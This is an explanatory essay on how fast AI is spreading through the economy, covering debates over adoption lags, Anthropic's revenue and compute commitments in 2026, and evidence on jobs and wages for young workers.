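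McCrory thought economists should have given more attention to diffusion. He cited research finding that the general-purpose technologies of the 20th century took about fifty years to spread through the economy, though he said AI was spreading much faster. Furman then brought up the J-curve. He felt he had written 900,000 lines of code in six months, which would make him more productive for the rest of his life, but he had little else to show for those months. McCrory agreed. He said internal barriers in large companies often keep data in separate places, and a model may achieve little until the company pays to reorganize the data and supply the missing context.

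The J-curve explains why firms might be spending heavily on AI with no visible benefit, but a firm that is wasting its money looks the same during the dip. The curve also assumes that the reorganizing ends. If a new model every few months makes the last set of procedures obsolete, a firm may stay near the bottom for longer than in the simple example.

Based on the tasks people do with Claude and how long they take, McCrory also estimated that current models, used as they are now, could add 1.8 percentage points to annual labor productivity growth. The Congressional Budget Office forecasts long-run economic growth of 1.7% a year, so this would roughly double it. Furman cautioned that the parts of the economy that can't be automated might limit overall growth.

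The estimate assumes that the gains reach the whole economy over ten years, so it can't settle how fast AI will spread. Over a decade, 1.8 points a year comes to about 20% more output per hour. Spread over fifty years, the same 20% would add less than 0.4 points a year, which nobody would notice in the statistics, while over three years it would add about 6 points a year. The estimate also leaves out any improvement in the models, so it is probably too low if Amodei is even roughly right about capability.

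### How AI might go around slow firms

The argument for almost no delay starts with AI research. It holds that even with a fixed amount of computing power and a roughly fixed amount of data, better AI could find more efficient ways to use both, which would produce still better AI. This loop might produce ten years of progress in six months. Researchers call it a software-only singularity because it requires no new chips. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, described the idea, though he doubts it, in a discussion that Patel hosted on 27 November. The transcript is published in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026).

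AI that came out of such a loop wouldn't need a food distributor's legal department to approve it. Its owner could use it to start a new food distributor, with no old software and no staff to retrain. If the new firm lacked warehouse robots, the AI could design some that existing car factories could build. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, describes something similar, with governments setting up special economic zones where AI-run factories make robots without the usual permits.

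McCrory mentioned a development at Harvard, which he called the "Coasean singularity", that would make such firms easier to start. The name refers to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that companies exist because finding, negotiating with and checking on outside suppliers is expensive. If AI agents did that work for almost nothing, a tiny firm could contract out most of the work that now takes a large organization. McCrory added that in Anthropic's tests, stronger models got better deals when they negotiated with weaker ones, and that people didn't notice the imbalance. A firm that put off upgrading might therefore lose money on every contract.

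Amodei accepts part of this. He expects startups to replace some slow adopters, and in his 2024 essay he wrote that intelligence would increasingly find ways around other limits. But he told Patel that he expected a "soft takeoff", with steep but smooth curves, because some things take time however clever the AI is. Doctors who want to know whether a cancer drug prevents relapse within two years have to follow patients for two years. AI might find an early sign in the blood that predicts relapse, which would shorten later trials, but showing that the sign is reliable would first require following patients too. Building factories and changing institutions' rules also take time.

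So the bypass works best against obstacles inside firms, such as procurement and old habits. It does much less to overcome biological limits, and it overcomes legal ones only if governments cooperate. Governments create the special zones in *AI 2027* by choice, and they could as easily choose to slow adoption. McCrory himself suggested that a tax on AI use could discourage firms from adopting too much of it, as a carbon tax discourages pollution.

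### Odds of an intelligence explosion

Patel expected a debate on 27 November, but found that his guests agreed more than he had thought. Kokotajlo saw a more than 50% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, leading to AI more competent than any human expert. He thought it slightly more likely than not that AI research would be fully automated in 2027. In the discussion, Erdil put the chance of a software-only singularity over the next three years at 10–20%, and his median date for full automation was 2040. He predicted that AI in 2027 would be able to beat any video game on the large online store Steam and control robots well enough to fold laundry at about human speed.

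Earlier that month, Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, had also appeared on Patel's podcast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes Patel's summary of Christiano's view that, without a slowdown, there is a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year.

These forecasts are mostly about capability. The adoption lag hardly matters in Christiano's scenario, because a system that could overthrow a government presumably wouldn't have to wait for organizations to buy it. The lag matters a great deal in the world Erdil considers more likely, where AI keeps improving quickly without an explosion. His date of 2040 is fourteen years away, which is well after Amodei's dates but much sooner than the pace of electrification would suggest.

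Amodei's middle position may be harder to hold than it looks. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor explained why they found it hard to compromise with the *AI 2027* view. According to daily.dev, they thought the two sides had fundamentally different assumptions about how technology affects society. Amodei combines one side's forecast of capability with many of the other side's obstacles to adoption. That makes sense as long as AI can reduce the obstacles without removing them, which is roughly what he believes. If AI could remove them, he would have no reason to expect a lag of even a year or two.

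### Any use and deep use

Current adoption figures can't test the case for almost no delay, because nobody has built an AI that does AI research on its own. They can test the case for decades only if they show how much people use AI as well as how many people use it. If 70 people in an office of 100 each ask a chatbot one five-minute question a week, adoption is 70% and AI plays a part in about six hours of work. If only five people use it, but throughout a 40-hour week, adoption is 5% and AI plays a part in 200 hours.

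Measured by the share of people who have used it, AI has spread faster than the personal computer. About 40% of American adults used generative AI by August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT came out, while only 20% had adopted the PC within three years of its mass-market release. Narayanan's slides also cite an estimate from the same research that AI was involved in only 0.5–3.5% of work hours. He and Kapoor object that the comparison with the PC ignores hours of use and price. A computer was a major purchase for a family in the early 1980s, whereas anyone can try a chatbot for free. They think AI may even have spread more slowly than the PC if measured by hours of use.

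More recent surveys find the same split. Groundwork Collaborative's *AI at Work* (2026), a survey of American workers conducted with the polling company Ipsos, found that three in ten used AI at work at least weekly. Among white-collar workers, 54% used it at least monthly, compared with 21% of blue-collar workers. Half of those who earned under $50,000 and had no college degree never used it at work. The surveys from last winter put average use at less than two hours a week.

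The Anthropic Economic Index, which McCrory's team publishes, shows what people use Claude for. It divides jobs into tasks using a US government classification. McCrory said at Harvard that in about half of American jobs, people use Claude for a quarter of the tasks, but there is no job in which they use it for all of them. This means that some people in such a job bring those tasks to Claude, though the typical person in the job may never have opened Claude. The index also leaves out other companies' models.

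McCrory also concluded from the data that people who got complex work out of Claude generally gave it complex instructions, and that the models succeeded more often when people stayed closely involved. The heaviest adopters were well-paid, highly skilled workers. If deep use requires that much expertise, giving everyone access won't be enough to spread it. But McCrory also said that the length of tasks models can do alone was doubling every four to seven months, so they may soon need much less help.

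*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) collected forecasts from 339 experts in industry, universities and government. Their median forecast was that AI would assist in 18% of American work hours by 2030, about four times the level when they were surveyed, which implies growth of roughly 32% a year. At that rate, AI would assist in half of all work hours by about 2034, several years later than Amodei expects but far sooner than forty years after ChatGPT's release.

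Even 18% would be a large change. If AI halves the time a task takes, increasing its use from 4.5% to 18% of hours would raise output per hour by about 13%, or nearly 2.5 points a year for five years. But so far, most executives report no gain. Perhaps AI saves less than half the time, or people don't use the time they save to produce more.

The panel may also be too cautious. Its median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and AI did so in 2026. But the panel could have underestimated AI's progress in mathematics and still be right about how fast offices will adopt it. Anthropic's revenue growth suggests much faster adoption than the figures for hours do, though a vendor can earn a lot from a few very heavy users while most employees barely change how they work.

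### Whether people disagree about capability or its effects

In *The AI expectations gap*, Anthropic economists Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) tried to measure where expectations about AI diverge by asking American adults and Anthropic's staff mostly the same questions. 박 (2026) describes the methods in *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, a detailed Korean summary. The polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults online in August and weighted the answers to match the population. Half of them answered questions about 2027 and half about 2030. In an internal poll the same month, 1,334 Anthropic employees answered questions about 2030.

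| Expectation or experience | American adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI can make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| AI can do at least 80% of their own current work by 2030 | 5% of workers | Over half |
| Average share of their own working hours AI can do by 2030 | 28% | 75% |
| A task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 26% of those who use AI at work | 59% |
| Economic growth in 2030 implied by the median person's answers | 5.4% | 17.1% |

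Staff and the public had similar views of what AI can do today. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. Sacher and colleagues therefore doubt that the groups have different theories of the labor market, and think they have had different experiences of AI. Beliefs about how much time AI saves contributed most to the gap in implied growth.

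This suggests that people disagree more about capability than about its effects, but time saved is partly a measure of each. Anthropic's staff have the newest models, an employer that wants them to use AI, and many tasks that suit it, such as coding. A clerk with the same model, old software and strict security rules would save less time. Some of the apparent disagreement about the technology could therefore come from the staff being years ahead in adoption, as we would expect from Amodei's account.

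A smaller problem is that 12% to 21% of the public, depending on the question, answered "don't know". The researchers left those answers out, and the staff had no such option. The public's views were fairly stable, though. When Morning Consult asked 7,613 adults the same questions in September, the share who expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 rose to 44%, and implied growth rose only to 5.6%.

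Comparing the public with AI insiders also can't explain why Narayanan and Amodei disagree, because both think about AI for a living and neither is typical of either group. To explain it, someone would have to ask people like them how long a firm needs to reorganize around a model that both agree is good enough.

The growth figures depend on Anthropic's economic model, which the company had used in September to describe three possible futures. *How AI might reshape the economy* (Brown, 2026) reported the projected size of the American economy in January 2030, up from about $31 trillion in January 2026. The last column of the table shows the average growth each projection implies.

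| Scenario | Economy in January 2030 | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | $33.56 trillion | 2.0% |
| Modest effects | $34.10 trillion | 2.4% |
| Substantial effects | $36.34 trillion | 4.1% |
| Extreme effects | $44.44 trillion | 9.4% |

Even the extreme scenario averages slightly less than the 10–20% a year that Amodei mentioned to Patel, though the median employee's answers imply growth within his range by 2030. The public's 5.4% is more surprising, at about three times the official long-run forecast. Either ordinary Americans expect an economic boom, or the model overstates the growth implied by their fairly modest expectations of AI. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) gives some support to the first explanation. In the October survey it describes, more than 7,300 adults expected AI to make the economy grow faster but didn't expect it to bring more jobs.

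## Revenue and the bet on computing power

Amodei relies on revenue to judge how fast AI is spreading. A survey can count a firm as a user because one employee once asked a chatbot a question, but revenue grows only if customers pay for more. He told Patel that Anthropic's revenue had grown from zero to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024 and to $9–10 billion in 2025, and by another few billion in January 2026. He called the tenfold growth "bizarre" and guessed that it would slow somewhat during 2026.

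These figures are annualized, meaning that recent revenue, usually one month's, is scaled up to a full year. For a company growing this fast, they are much higher than what it has actually taken in. Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

Amodei also saw tenfold growth as a sign of delay. Anthropic was doing everything it could to grow twenty- or thirtyfold a year, he said, but large customers took time to buy. The length of that delay matters a great deal to Anthropic because it has to order computing power long before it knows how much customers will want.

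### Why not buy more?

In late 2025, Amodei told interviewers that Anthropic bought computing power more responsibly than its competitors. That December, he said he would "rather have the largest revenue than the largest data center" (reprinted in Fortune, 2026). Patel couldn't reconcile this with Amodei's forecast of a country of geniuses in one to three years. He thought anyone who expected that should want the biggest data center they could get, because a system that can do everything a Nobel Prize winner does would have a market worth trillions of dollars.

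Amodei replied that he was cautious because AI would spread through the economy fast, but not infinitely fast. A data center takes a year or two to build or reserve, so early in 2026 he had to decide how much computing power to have in 2027. If revenue kept growing tenfold each year, it would rise from $10 billion to $100 billion by December 2026 and $1 trillion by December 2027. To be ready, Anthropic would have to order $1 trillion of computing power a year, starting at the end of 2027. He assumed a five-year commitment, for a total of $5 trillion.

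If revenue grew fivefold a year, it would reach only $250 billion at the end of 2027, when the $1 trillion bills would begin. The table shows each case through 2028, assuming revenue keeps growing at the same rate.

| Revenue growth | Annualized revenue, end of 2027 | Revenue during 2028 | After paying $1 trillion for computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold a year | $1 trillion | $3.9 trillion | $2.9 trillion left |
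| Fivefold a year | $250 billion | $620 billion | $380 billion short |
| Tenfold, but a year late | $100 billion | $390 billion | $610 billion short |

In the last case, the buyer is wrong only about the year, and revenue reaches $1 trillion by the end of 2028. But the buyer has to pay its suppliers throughout 2028, and few lenders would advance $610 billion to a company that had just missed its forecast by a factor of ten.

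Amodei's numbers make the danger look a bit worse than it is. He said that even revenue of $800 billion would mean bankruptcy, but a company still growing tenfold a year would get from $800 billion to $1 trillion in about five weeks, so his claim is true only if growth has nearly stopped. He also assumed that the company would spend all of its expected revenue on computing. Later in the interview, he described a simplified AI company that pays $100 billion a year for computing and earns $150 billion. At that ratio, a company expecting $1 trillion would order about $670 billion of computing. With fivefold growth, it would be about $50 billion short over 2028, which it might survive, but it would be about $280 billion short if its revenue came a year late.

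The company in the simplified example uses half of its computing power to serve customers and half to train the next model, and makes a profit of $50 billion. If demand is higher than expected, it can move computers from research to serving customers and make more profit. If demand is lower, its researchers have plenty of computers, but the company may lose money. So Amodei thinks profit in this industry mostly shows whether a company underestimated demand. Patel asked whether he was predicting a profit because Anthropic was systematically buying too little computing power. Amodei said no, and that he meant only that demand was hard to predict.

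### From 10 gigawatts to trillions of dollars

Patel then pointed out that even the longest of Amodei's timelines seemed to call for $10 trillion of computing by 2029. Amodei answered that he thought the whole industry was building 10–15 gigawatts of data centers in 2026, measured by the electrical power they draw, and that this roughly tripled each year. He thought each gigawatt, about the output of one large nuclear reactor, cost $10–15 billion a year.

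| Year | Gigawatts | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10–15 | $100–225 billion |
| 2027 | 30–40 | $300–600 billion |
| 2028 | about 100 | $1–1.5 trillion |
| 2029 | about 300 | $3–4.5 trillion |

He concluded that the industry would be spending "multiple trillions a year by 2028 or 2029". His own figures reach that level in 2029. If they cover only what the industry builds each year, including data centers from earlier years raises the 2029 total by nearly half, to $4.4–6.8 trillion.

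Amodei made this estimate in his head by simply extending a trend. Three hundred gigawatts is well over half of average US electricity use, so power plants and transmission lines could slow the tripling even if the money were available. He also told Patel that nobody could sell Anthropic $10 trillion of computing for mid-2027, because that much didn't exist.

The estimate meets part of Patel's challenge, since the industry as a whole was expanding about as fast as he thought it should. Patel then did the same calculation for Anthropic and estimated that it would be spending about $100 billion a year if it had 10 gigawatts by 2027 or 2028. Amodei wouldn't give figures for his own company but said Patel's were too small.

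### Does the caution fit the confidence?

Patel told Amodei that his view seemed compatible with the belief that AI is ten years away from generating trillions of dollars. "That's just not my view," Amodei replied, and repeated that he expected trillions in revenue before 2030.

His purchases are consistent with that. He gave only even odds that the country of geniuses would arrive by early 2029 and expected revenue to lag behind it, so by his own estimates the chance of needing $1 trillion of computing at the end of 2027 was far below half. Even someone 80% sure of needing that much would accept a one-in-five chance of ruin by buying it. A company that buys too little loses sales and some research, but it can order more the next year. People with very different timelines could therefore place the same order for 2027, so Anthropic's spending is weak evidence of what Amodei believes and of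 whether he is right.

Patel's better argument about diffusion was that if JPMorgan or Moderna didn't want to use the geniuses, the geniuses could start their own companies, or the AI company could put them to work on better AI. Slow customers would then hardly matter. Amodei answered by asking what would happen if the geniuses arrived in mid-2028 instead of mid-2027. That is a doubt about capability, though he had begun by saying he was surer of capability than of diffusion. A year's error in either would be just as expensive, so the argument for caution still holds, but it doesn't depend on slow diffusion.

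He also doubted that spending $1 trillion a year on computing would bring much more progress than spending $300 billion. Model quality rises roughly with the logarithm of computing power, so each additional dollar improves a model less. Patel thought the difference would matter if a competitor spent the trillion. Amodei agreed there was some gain but said the competitor might go bankrupt first.

### Anthropic's revenue in 2026

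Anthropic's revenue grew much faster in the following months than Amodei had guessed. Annualized revenue was $14 billion in the month of the interview, according to the newsletter Augment Pulse. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* reports $47 billion by late May, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) gives the latest figure, $81 billion at the end of October. That was $10 billion more than a month earlier, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic：截至今年10月底，年化营收约为810亿美元* (2026).

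| Period | Annualized revenue | Growth if the pace lasted a year |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 to late May 2026 | $9 billion to $47 billion | About fiftyfold |
| Late May to end of September | $47 billion to $71 billion | 3.4-fold |
| October | $71 billion to $81 billion | 4.9-fold |

If Anthropic's revenue grew in November and December as it did in October, it would reach about $105 billion at the end of 2026, slightly more than the $100 billion in Amodei's tenfold case. But most of that growth came before June. Since then, revenue has grown at or below the fivefold rate he used in his example of how a company could go bankrupt.

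Documents that Anthropic filed with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public show revenue of $11.6 billion for the second quarter and $17.0 billion for the third (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Revenue grew 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown mainly to problems with Anthropic's models at a time when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressing people. He also mentions claims that customers use less AI in the summer. If he is right, Anthropic's growth slowed mostly because of competition, and AI as a whole may have kept spreading as fast as before.

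### Too little computing power

Anthropic seems to have made the less expensive of the two mistakes Amodei described, ordering too little computing in advance. In the third quarter it spent $5.0 billion on computing under short-term contracts, which it said cost much more than computing ordered years ahead. According to Rijo, this was the main reason Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third. The loss also included $2.0 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Without those charges, Anthropic would have made about $1.4 billion.

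Amodei had told Patel that a company makes money when it underestimates demand, and that Anthropic could be profitable as early as 2026 if revenue grew fast enough. The second quarter fits that account, but his simplified example assumes a company with a fixed number of computers, whereas Anthropic could rent more at short notice and did so at a high price. Still, underestimating demand only reduced Anthropic's profit margin and didn't endanger the company.

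Anthropic also spends a far larger share of its computing on research than the simplified company does. In the first half of 2026, it paid $2.4 billion for the computing that served customers and $9.7 billion, about 80% of the total, for research and development, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). Patel had argued that a company expecting fast progress should spend well over 50% on research, and Anthropic apparently does.

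### A $900 billion commitment

By November Anthropic had committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, and expected half of that to fall due by the end of 2030, EconoTimes reports. Some payments run until 2045, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). The total excludes a further $150–175 billion in estimated payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

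This is smaller than the bet that Amodei told Patel he wouldn't make, which was $1 trillion every year. AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026) puts the payments due in the twelve months from October 2026 at $69.8 billion. That leaves about $380 billion for the following three and a quarter years, or $117 billion a year. At Amodei's prices, this pays for 8–12 gigawatts, close to the 10 gigawatts that he told Patel was too low. At the ratio in his simplified company, that spending would support revenue of about $175 billion a year, roughly twice the October level. So Anthropic has not yet ordered enough computing for trillions in revenue. It has another year or two to place orders for 2029 and 2030, and Mowshowitz expects it to need more than it has ordered.

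Anthropic also has some protection, although Amodei had said there was "no hedge on earth" for a company that bought $1 trillion of computing and earned less. About $213.8 billion of the commitments come with a right to cancel or depend on conditions not yet met. Its contract with SpaceX, worth $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, lets either side leave with 90 days' notice, according to the investment site inter.capital. SpaceX could therefore leave when Anthropic needs the computers most.

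If revenue stopped growing at $81 billion, the computing bills due in the next year would take about 86% of it, leaving the rest for staff and other costs. Anthropic could cover a shortfall for a while, since it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, according to Nolan. In November it raised $81.3 billion in the largest initial share sale in history, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Investors valued the company at about $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day's trading, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). That price makes sense only if investors expect revenue to keep growing for years.

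### Forecasts that were too low

Most people who made forecasts about AI revenue in 2025 guessed too low. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to reach $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July.

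Even *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress, put the largest AI company's annualized revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. The only revenue forecast Todd found that might prove too high was his own, which had the leading AI companies reaching $225 billion by the end of 2026.

These results fit Amodei's view better than the view that AI products would sell slowly. His slow case, in which revenue reaches the low hundreds of billions by 2028, also looks easy to beat. If OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue doubled each year, it would reach $400 billion by July 2028. However, $100 billion is only about 0.2% of the $50 trillion that Patel estimated the world pays in wages. Todd also notes that there have been no large effects on economic output or employment so far, as he and most other forecasters expected.

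The industry needs much more revenue than this. *A Budding Consensus on AI Revenues* (Bernstein and Cummings, 2026), by two economists who think AI is a bubble, compares several independent estimates. These suggest that companies will need another $2.4–3.0 trillion a year in AI revenue by 2030 to justify their spending, about five or six times what they earn now. Revenue would have to grow 50–57% a year for four years. Anthropic is growing much faster than that, but the whole industry would have to reach that rate. Amodei's forecast of trillions in revenue before 2030 is therefore close to what the industry needs to break even. A five-year lag between capable models and revenue, which he thought unlikely, could leave many companies unable to recover their money.

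### What revenue can't show

Much of Anthropic's revenue comes from programming. Futurum Group names business use and Claude Code as the main causes of its growth. In *The AI Boom Is Impressive. Can It Last?* (Lorica, 2026), the podcast hosts discuss dependence on coding as one of the company's risks. At the nearly $17,000 per developer in Amodei's example of a large company, fewer than five million developers could account for all $81 billion, and the world has many more than that. Anthropic could therefore have reached its present size without AI spreading much beyond software, the field where Amodei expected it to spread fastest.

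Some of the money comes from other technology companies that build products on Claude. Suppose a startup sells a coding tool for $20 a month and pays Anthropic $30 for the computing each customer uses. Anthropic records $30 of revenue, but the customer has shown only that the tool is worth $20 to him. The startup's investors pay the other $10. Adding the two companies' revenue would count the customer's $20 twice. Patel joked that Anthropic should have bought a billion dollars of its own products to keep the curve going.

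Anthropic's reported revenue also depends on how it accounts for Claude sales made through other companies' cloud services. It can record either the full price the customer pays or only the part it keeps. Futurum Group wrote that Anthropic's method made its headline figures look larger than those of companies that record only the part they keep.

Some customers may also be only experimenting with AI. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many can cut back or leave with little or no notice, according to Kahn. In June customers had firmly committed to only about $10.8 billion of future purchases, far less than Anthropic owes its suppliers. A firm that gives every department a budget to try AI can add as much revenue as one that has reorganized its work around AI, but it may stop spending if it decides the trial failed.

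However, Rijo's figures suggest that most of the spending goes beyond first trials. Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900% in September, which normally means that customers from a year earlier, including those who have since left, now spend nine times as much in total. Total quarterly revenue grew about twelvefold over the same year, so most of the growth probably came from existing customers. More than 11,900 customers had spent at least $100,000 in the past year, about the cost of one office worker, and roughly 250 had spent over $10 million. Companies rarely increase their spending ninefold on something they find useless, although some may do so because their competitors are spending more.

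Even lasting revenue measures only what customers pay, which can differ from what they gain. The developers in METR's first trial thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down, and a manager could easily renew a subscription because of such reports. Revenue can also understate the gain. If a model does $1,000 worth of work for $10, only the $10 appears in revenue. Price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue between the second and third quarters, according to Nolan. Without them, revenue would have grown 52% instead of 47%, for the same amount of use. A firm that runs a freely available model on its own computers adds nothing to any AI company's sales, however much work the model does.

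## What has happened to jobs

American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, slightly lower than when Amodei warned eighteen months earlier that AI could push it to 10–20%. Other figures suggested a weak job market. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, although analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. The government also lowered its earlier figures for September and October by 78,000 jobs.

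Unemployment fell anyway because the official rate counts only people who are looking for work, and fewer were looking. The labor force shrank by 178,000 in November and by a million over the year. Some of those people may have stopped looking after losing their jobs to AI, but there are too few to hide a large effect. The American labor force is about 170 million, so if the whole missing million had lost their jobs to AI and kept looking, unemployment would be about 4.6%.

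Immigration probably explains part of the decline. Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026) quotes the economist Dean Baker, who said that with net immigration close to zero, even the recent average of 47,000 new jobs a month would keep unemployment from rising. According to Rainey, the economist Carl Weinberg told clients that employers had few idle people left to hire. But wages rose only 3% over the year while prices rose 3.7%, and employers competing for scarce workers would normally have to raise wages more.

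### McCrory's essay and Amodei's forecast

Anthropic's Peter McCrory looked for the effect of AI more directly in a July essay on X. Lichtenberg reports that McCrory found AI had caused no material rise in American unemployment, which stood at 4.2% in June. There were about as many job openings as unemployed people, and the share of prime-age adults with a job was close to its highest in decades.

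McCrory also compared workers whose jobs include many tasks that people use Claude to automate with workers whose jobs include few. If AI were putting people out of work, unemployment should have risen faster in the more exposed jobs, and it hadn't. The main weakness is that government statistics classify unemployed people by their last job. A graduate who has never had a job therefore belongs to neither group, and newcomers are the people Amodei was most worried about. The comparison would also miss a copywriter who lost her job to AI and now works in a shop.

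McCrory didn't expect AI to make unemployment noticeably higher within another year either. This conflicts with only the early part of Amodei's forecast, which runs to 2030 or 2031 depending on which of his statements you count from. The earliest date in his range was May 2026, and the jump hadn't happened by then. For unemployment to reach 10% by May 2030, about 10 million more people would have to be out of work, or nearly 250,000 more every month from now on. Unemployment rose faster than that between December 2007 and October 2009, when it went from 5% to 10%.

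Amodei's and McCrory's explanations are harder to reconcile than their dates. In January, Amodei called AI a "general labor substitute for humans". McCrory called its abilities "stubbornly jagged", good at some of the tasks in a job and poor at others, and pointed out that people who know a subject well get more out of Claude and recover better when it makes a mistake. A general substitute for humans wouldn't need an expert to use it. However, McCrory was describing the models of mid-2026, and he accepted that AI could have far larger effects if it began to automate innovation.

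### Young workers in exposed jobs

McCrory did find that hiring had softened over the past year for young people in the jobs most exposed to AI. The best-known evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), which uses monthly payroll records up to September 2025 from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations, such as software engineering and customer service, had fallen 16% relative to less exposed ones.

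A relative decline in employment can sound larger than the actual loss of jobs. Suppose a firm has 100 young programmers and 100 young warehouse workers, and later has 92 programmers and 110 warehouse workers. Employment of programmers has fallen 16% relative to that of warehouse workers, but the firm has only 8% fewer programmers. Comparing workers within the same firm removes the effect of anything that hits the whole firm, such as losing a big customer.

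Several details point toward AI. Experienced workers' employment held steady, and the losses came mostly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to help with them. The result also held when Brynjolfsson and colleagues excluded technology firms, and when they excluded jobs that people can do from home.

Critics mostly question whether AI is the cause. Between March 2022 and July 2023 the Federal Reserve raised interest rates from near zero to above 5%, which made long projects such as new software more expensive to finance. Many companies had also hired too many programmers during the pandemic. Comparing workers within a firm doesn't rule out these explanations if they affected its programmers more than its warehouse workers. A firm that wants fewer programmers for any reason will often stop hiring before it lays anyone off, so young workers would suffer most even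 without AI. Leaving out technology firms only partly addresses these objections, because banks and retailers employ programmers too.

Anthropic's researchers found a similar but weaker pattern early in 2026. According to a summary on the website State of AI, the rate at which people aged 22 to 25 found jobs in exposed occupations had fallen by about 14% since ChatGPT came out, with no such fall among people over 25. The researchers called the result "barely statistically significant", meaning that a slightly weaker one could have been chance. They counted the jobs people entered rather than the jobs they had lost, so that graduates with no previous occupation could be included. City AM's *Anthropic* reports that the company's researchers also expected firms' use of AI to lag behind its abilities for years because of legal constraints, technical integration and the need for human oversight,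 which are much the same reasons Amodei had given Patel.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues had found that employers adjusted mainly through employment and hardly through pay. Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, found nearly the opposite. They compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using data on what people do with Claude to determine which were exposed to AI. After 2023, real wage growth in the exposed occupations was 6.7% lower, but they detected no effect on employment. They estimated the loss at $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each.

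The employment results may not conflict. If people aged 22 to 25 make up a tenth of an occupation, a 16% fall in their number reduces the total by only 1.6%, which a study of whole occupations could easily miss. The pay results are harder to explain. Edlich and Slok found the largest loss, 24.3%, among service workers and no significant loss among top earners, although surveys show well-paid people use AI most. Low earners' pay had risen unusually fast after the pandemic, so part of the later slowdown may have had nothing to do with AI.

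### Anthropic's own workforce

The most detailed evidence about a single firm comes from Anthropic. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) combined the company's employment records with data on employees' Claude use, output and calendars, and with scorecards from job interviews. They also held 17 in-depth interviews with employees, according to Wallstreetcn's Chinese summary, *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*.

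Since early 2025, junior employees' share of new technical hires had fallen from 27% to 9%, and their share of all technical staff from 21% to 14%. In January 2026, managers in the core technical teams began to talk about needing fewer juniors. In an internal survey that April, about a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI.

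These percentages come from a company that was growing extremely fast. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) points out that Anthropic tripled in size and still hires more technical staff than before. If its technical departments also tripled, every 100 people with 21 juniors became 300 people with 42 juniors, so the number of juniors would have doubled while their share fell by a third. A company that cut its junior hiring as sharply without growing would soon have very few juniors left.

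Hiring managers now care more about judgment and the ability to work alone, and less about technical expertise. In The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*, Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, gave a similar reason for hiring more experienced people. He said researchers used to need large teams to run their experiments, but Claude now does that work, so "the returns on intuition are much greater". Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, saw a danger in this, because senior engineers start out as junior ones. A company can avoid the problem by hiring people trained elsewhere, but this doesn't work for a whole industry.

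### Six agent hours for every employee hour

In March 2026, AI agents at Anthropic passed its employees in total hours worked, counting both the agents that people direct and those that run by themselves. By August, the agents that employees direct were alone working six hours for every hour an employee worked. In the research departments, they worked 19 hours for every employee hour, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study.

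An hour of agent work is not equivalent to an hour of human work, because an agent might finish a person's morning of work in two minutes or spend an hour on the wrong approach. If agent hours were as productive as employee hours, output per employee would be seven times what employees could produce alone. The study did find large increases in some kinds of output. Engineers made 5.1 times as many commits (saved changes to the code) as in December 2025, each salesperson closed more sales, and the company processed more contracts.

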